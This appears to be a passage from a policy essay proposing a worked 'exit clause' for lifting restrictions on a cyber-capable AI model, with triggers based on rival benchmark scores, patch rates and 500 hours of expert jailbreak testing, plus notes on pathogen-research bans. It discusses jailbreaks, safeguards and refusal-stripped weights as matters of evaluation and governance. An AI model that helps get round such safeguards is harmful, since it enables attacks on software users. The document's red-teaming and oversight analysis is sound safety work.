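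Some of the benefits may also come from safer work. Opponents of gain-of-function research would rather fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, or faster ways to make new vaccines. Supporters answer that viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them, and that only experiments can show which mutations to watch for. This is a fair argument for a few carefully reviewed projects, but not for having many laboratories make such viruses, and one escape could do more harm than the research had ever prevented.

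The best objection to the restriction is that it doesn't reach everybody who might do the work. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in a 2023 study that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The 2026 ban covers only federal money, and by the policy's own account, stopping all such work would require a new law. But the work is much harder to copy than software because it takes trained people, a secure laboratory and time. Withholding the largest source of money therefore probably prevents a good deal of it.

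Officials could defend a narrow ban for decades on these grounds, provided they kept reviewing whether it still made sense. They would need a condition for lifting it that doesn't depend on proving a virus harmless, such as enough people having received a vaccine that protects against nearly all strains of influenza. The original reason never fitted the suspended antibody and tuberculosis projects well, and they are waiting for an administrative step instead.

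### AI abilities in biology

The 2026 policy mostly leaves AI out. It doesn't ban purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. The rules apply once somebody plans to make the agent. For the design stage, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

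The government has thus put its control at the point where a design becomes a physical thing, and it is tightening a related control. Under a new national screening policy, recipients of federal research money have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the policy, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for machines that make DNA in the laboratory, according to Harvard Medical School. If such checks work well, an AI model's advice becomes less dangerous, which would give a developer a reason to loosen its own rules. But this requirement applies to recipients of federal money, and an attacker presumably isn't one.

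A model that coaches people through work with viruses has the same worst case as the second history, so a developer shouldn't expect a run of months without incident to prove that opening access is safe. Unlike virologists, the developer can test the dangerous ability without creating the danger, for example by measuring how much a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks. Such tests would show how much help the model gives, but not how many people would misuse it.

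The recombinant DNA committee is still a good model for everything short of that worst case. The life-science programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run have to handle toxicology, vaccine work and much ordinary virology. Most of this work could move to a less restricted level one topic at a time, as K-12 work did under the committee. Someone needs to be assigned that job and given a deadline. Otherwise a harmless topic can end up restricted, like the tuberculosis grants, because nobody has finished writing the rules.

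## A worked exit clause, tested on Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with no end date and no test for ending it. Anthropic could have published a clause like the following that day. The clause suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers, has strong cyber abilities and is open only to partners. The numbers are reasonable guesses. A developer with better data should change them, but only before the restriction starts.

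### The clause

1. From 7 April 2026 only partners may use the model, because no model open to unvetted users matches it at (a) finding software flaws, (b) writing exploits or (c) attacking networks.
2. A model matches an ability if it completes 90 per cent as many listed tasks as the version partners first received, in as many attempts and at up to twice the cost.
3. Within 14 days of the Tester's report, we will open to everyone:
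   - any ability that an outside model matches
   - any ability at which an outside model reaches 65 per cent, if maintainers have patched 80 per cent of the serious flaws partners reported by 6 July
   - the rest of the model, if 500 hours of expert attacks complete no more than 2 of 100 restricted tasks.
4. Customers get scan results and patches within 60 days. Vetted defenders may apply within 120.
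5. The restriction lapses on 4 October 2026. Our chief executive may renew it for one ability at a time, for 90 days, by publishing a Tester's result under 30 days old that shows no match.
6. The Tester is [public body]. It publishes scores, costs and methods. [Outside arbiter] rules on objections within 30 days.
7. Help with attacking physical infrastructure may stay restricted for a separate stated reason, renewed yearly.
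8. We may close a hosted ability again for 14 days if it enables serious attacks that outside models can't. Extensions need new evidence from the Tester and end after 60 days.
9. Nothing here permits the release of weights.

The triggers determine when the developer must open access. The developer can still open a hosted model sooner, subject to its ordinary safety policy.

### Why these terms and not others

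The clause restricts abilities rather than named models because model names go out of date. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent, according to Anthropic. A restriction on "Mythos" would not have covered Opus 5.5, a model from a cheaper line with similar skills.

One name can also refer to two models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes that the stronger version of Mythos Preview arrived without a new release. The clause therefore compares rivals with the version partners first received, and the Tester should record that version's results on the first day.

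Only completed tasks count towards a match, because partial credit can mislead. ExploitBench grades 16 stages of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without ever reaching the last stage. The nearest alternative is to set a fixed task and price, such as a browser exploit for $500, which is simpler but requires guessing the right price in advance.

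There is decent evidence that testers can measure whether one model's capabilities match another's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI got the same result on its short tasks.

For safeguards, the developer could instead promise to open the model when no known jailbreak rates above level 1 on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. The scale already discounts anything attackers can do with other tools, but a model that nobody had attacked would pass, and Anthropic does the scoring. Requiring 500 hours of expert work and an outside tester avoids both problems.

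The repair trigger is based on the share of flaws patched in a batch set on 6 July, so flaws that partners find later don't push the target further away. A plain count of patches can only go up, and it doesn't show how many flaws remain. CyberScoop reported such a count for Claude Security, which ran on the public Opus 4.8 and had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A developer can bring this trigger closer by paying for repairs. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

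As access widens, scan results and patches come first because sharing them is less risky than giving direct access to the model. Vetted defenders come next. A developer could open the safeguarded model to the public before either step, as Anthropic did, but that doesn't help the security teams whose work the safeguards block.

A term of 180 days gives partners time to repair the first batch of flaws and is about as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. Ninety days would probably have forced a renewal before there was much to learn, and a year would have left the restriction in place long after rivals had the same abilities.

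The main alternative to a lapse is a review, with the restriction continuing by default. This is safer if everybody forgets the date, but it lets a developer keep the restriction by doing nothing. Under the clause, renewal takes one recent test and a signature, so a developer with a good case can renew easily. The weak point is that a justified restriction could lapse if the Tester is too busy to run the test, so the developer should name a second testing body as a reserve.

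The clause divides the decision among three parties: the Tester measures, the developer carries out the result, and the arbiter hears objections. The developer knows the model best and could do all three jobs, but it also sells the restricted access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best home for work like Project Glasswing, and such a body could appoint the arbiter.

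### How the triggers combine

A simpler clause would open everything once a set number of the three triggers had fired, whether one, two or all three. Suppose each trigger has a 10 per cent chance of firing when opening would be a mistake and a 70 per cent chance when it would be right. If the triggers fire independently, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of opening by mistake | Chance of opening when it is right |
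|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger | 27% | 97% |
| Any two | 3% | 78% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34% |

Requiring all three triggers would keep many restrictions that ought to end, and accepting any one would open access by mistake about a quarter of the time. Requiring any two is a compromise, but it treats the triggers as interchangeable, which they aren't. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a restriction protects nobody, even if maintainers are far behind on patches. Strong safeguards don't justify letting the public write exploits, because their purpose is to block exploit requests.

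The clause therefore lets a trigger lift a restriction by itself only where it removes the reason for that restriction. A match opens access to the matched ability, though a single inflated test result could do so too soon. Good safeguards allow access to the rest of the model, but somebody may later find a jailbreak that unlocks the blocked abilities.

Repair is never enough alone, since a patch protects only the people who install it and does nothing about flaws that nobody has found. But it can help justify opening access when outside models are fairly close. Suppose a release would add harm of 100 a month if nobody else had the ability, while restricting it deprives users of benefits worth 20. If outside tools already cover 65 per cent of the harm, the release would add only 35, and repairs would have to remove about 43 per cent of that to bring it down to 20. Patches for 80 per cent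 of the flaws would achieve this if a little over half of users installed them. This is the least certain route, because the share of test tasks that outside models can complete is only a rough guide to the share of harm they cover.

### Published proposals for tiered release

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) asked developers to publish Responsible Access Policies. A developer would test what a model can do under each style of access, such as chat, fine-tuning (further training by the user) or downloadable weights. It would assess the risk from each group of users and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. It would also state what would have to change for it to reverse a decision.

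The clause does this for one model and gives numbers and a date, which Kembery and Reed leave to each developer. They are more thorough about users, because they would compare each group's skills, time and resources and keep the comparison up to date, while the clause only divides users into partners, customers, vetted defenders and the public.

They disagree with the clause about the default. They want a developer to promise not to offer any form of access without a clear safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that release is safe, whereas the clause lets access open because a date has passed. Özcan and colleagues also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to open a model. For models above a danger threshold, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or letting researchers work with a model in a sealed environment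 without holding the weights.

Their default is better for weights. For a hosted model, letting the restriction lapse is reasonable because the developer can close access again within a day. Without a lapse, the restriction could continue indefinitely because nobody had paid for a safety case.

### The clause on 4 October 2026

The published record is incomplete, so the comparison for finding flaws and writing exploits has to use Mythos 5, which is about as strong as the April version or slightly stronger.

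| Trigger | Evidence by 4 October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match at finding flaws | GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 | Probably fired around the start of September |
| Match at writing exploits | GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0, so it reached 70 per cent | Not fired |
| Match at attacking networks | Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, Mythos Preview 6 times | Not fired by any open-weight model |
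| 65 per cent plus repair | GLM-5.3 was above 65 per cent on exploits, but the share of flaws patched is unknown | Not measurable |
| Safeguards | Thousands of hours of testing and no universal jailbreak, but no failure rate on a fixed set of tasks | Not measurable |

The clause was probably met for finding flaws, but this is uncertain because Z.ai reported the scores itself and all the best models do well on CyberGym. For attacking networks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Mythos 5 on The Last Ones by July. Whether it counted depends on how much help an unvetted user could get despite its safeguards, and no tester had published that.

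The repair figures are the most disappointing. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and users of Claude Security had patched 2,100. These figures don't give a repair rate of 21 per cent, because the second came from a different model and may not include any of the partners' flaws.

The safeguards may well have been good enough. In June, Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing. If an outside tester had spent 500 of those hours on a fixed list of 100 tasks and published the score, the trigger would have been measurable.

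By 4 October, finding flaws would already have been open to everyone, as it was in reality. The restrictions on the other two abilities would have lapsed unless Anthropic renewed them. The official tests of Kimi K3, from July, would have been too old, so Anthropic would have needed a September test of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 would very likely have fallen short, and the restrictions would have continued until 2 January 2027.

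If Anthropic had missed the date, anyone could have asked Mythos for exploits at the start of "Black October". Lambert cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were already under strain that month, and more exploits would have added to it. This is the main danger of a lapse, though a company of Anthropic's size is unlikely to forget a date it has published.

The first renewal would have ended early for network attacks. AISI published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, so the clause would have opened this ability to everyone by 22 December, except for attacks on physical infrastructure. Exploit writing would have needed its own test, because AISI's result came from simulated networks.

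The clause would have made the most difference to defenders who weren't partners. Customers would have had scans from Mythos Preview by 6 June, but they actually got scans from its successor on 21 August. Vetted defenders could have applied by 5 August instead of 6 October. Both earlier dates look achievable, since Claude Security was already running on Opus 4.8 by early June.

### The same test with a different threshold

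The record doesn't include GLM-5.3's count of completed exploits, so the rerun uses ExploitBench scores, which give partial credit. The rerun changes only the share of Mythos 5's score that a rival has to reach.

| Threshold | First open-weight model to reach it | When its weights were due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | None by 4 October | |
| 65 per cent | GLM-5.3, with 54.4 | End of August |
| 40 per cent | Kimi K3, with 32.2 | Late July |

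The score for Kimi K3 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Any threshold from 70 to 100 per cent gives the same result, but a threshold of 65 per cent would have opened exploit writing about five weeks before the deadline. That would have been too early, since Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. A threshold of 40 per cent would have opened exploit writing because of a model that hadn't completed any full exploits.

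The starting score matters as much as the threshold. If the April version of Mythos Preview would have scored 60 on ExploitBench rather than 78, GLM-5.3 would have passed a 90 per cent threshold. The choice of test can also decide the outcome. According to Epoch AI, early benchmarks failed to show a large gap in exploit writing between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

### Closing access again

A developer must be able to close a hosted ability quickly, before it has all the facts, and the clause allows that for 14 days. To keep the ability closed longer, the developer needs evidence that the Tester obtained after the closure began, such as an attack traced to the model or a test showing that a jailbreak still works. Repeating the original report doesn't count. After 60 days, the developer must reopen access or write a new restriction with its own reason, triggers and date.

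The June 2026 order is a good test, although it came from the government, which a developer's clause wouldn't have bound. A 14-day limit would have run out on 26 June, and Fable 5 would have come back five days earlier than it did. An extension would have been hard to justify, since all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration that had caused the alarm.

A wave of attacks such as Black October wouldn't be enough either, unless someone showed that the model was contributing to it. In many cases the developer can tighten a classifier instead of closing off a capability altogether. Anthropic has promised to start on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

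None of this works for weights that people have downloaded. Suppose a mistaken release adds 20 units of harm a month. If the developer notices after two weeks and closes a hosted model, the mistake does 10 units of harm. With downloaded weights, the harm continues until other open models catch up. If that takes six months, the total is 120. A developer willing to accept a 12 per cent chance of being wrong about a hosted model should therefore accept only a 1 per cent chance for downloadable weights.

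A stricter test for releasing weights could have four parts:

- Another open-weight model already matches every dangerous ability, including those in biology, because a download contains all of them.
- The Tester has measured the model with its refusals trained away.
- At least 90 days have passed since the rival's weights came out, so that some evidence of harm could appear.
- The passing of a date never releases weights.

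Mythos would have failed this test in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but that result didn't cover exploit writing or biology, and Kimi's weights had been public for only about a month.

### A checklist for judging a clause

The first four faults most often make a clause useless, and a clause with any of them needs rewriting. The others weaken it.

| Question to ask | Fault if the answer is no | Example |
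|---|---|---|
| Would two strangers with the same data agree on whether the condition holds? | Unmeasurable condition | "Highly robust safeguards" |
| Does the target stay where it is when the developer releases a better model? | Moving target | Rivals have to match the newest Mythos |
| Does something happen if the review finds no good reason, or never takes place? | Review without consequence | Anthropic's promise to report within 90 days |
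| Could the decider end the restriction without losing money or influence? | Decider who gains from delay | A developer that sells vetted access judges its own triggers |
| Does the clause list the restricted abilities? | The developer can lift whichever restriction it likes | "General access" |
| Must somebody publish the evidence? | Outsiders can't object | The June order |
| Does each ability that stays restricted have its own reason and date? | A permanent tier that nobody decided to create | Exploit writing after October 2026 |
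| Does an emergency closure end without new evidence? | A temporary measure that stays | The 2025 pause on pathogen research |
| Do weights need a stricter test than hosted access? | A mistake that nobody can undo | A lapse date that also releases the weights |
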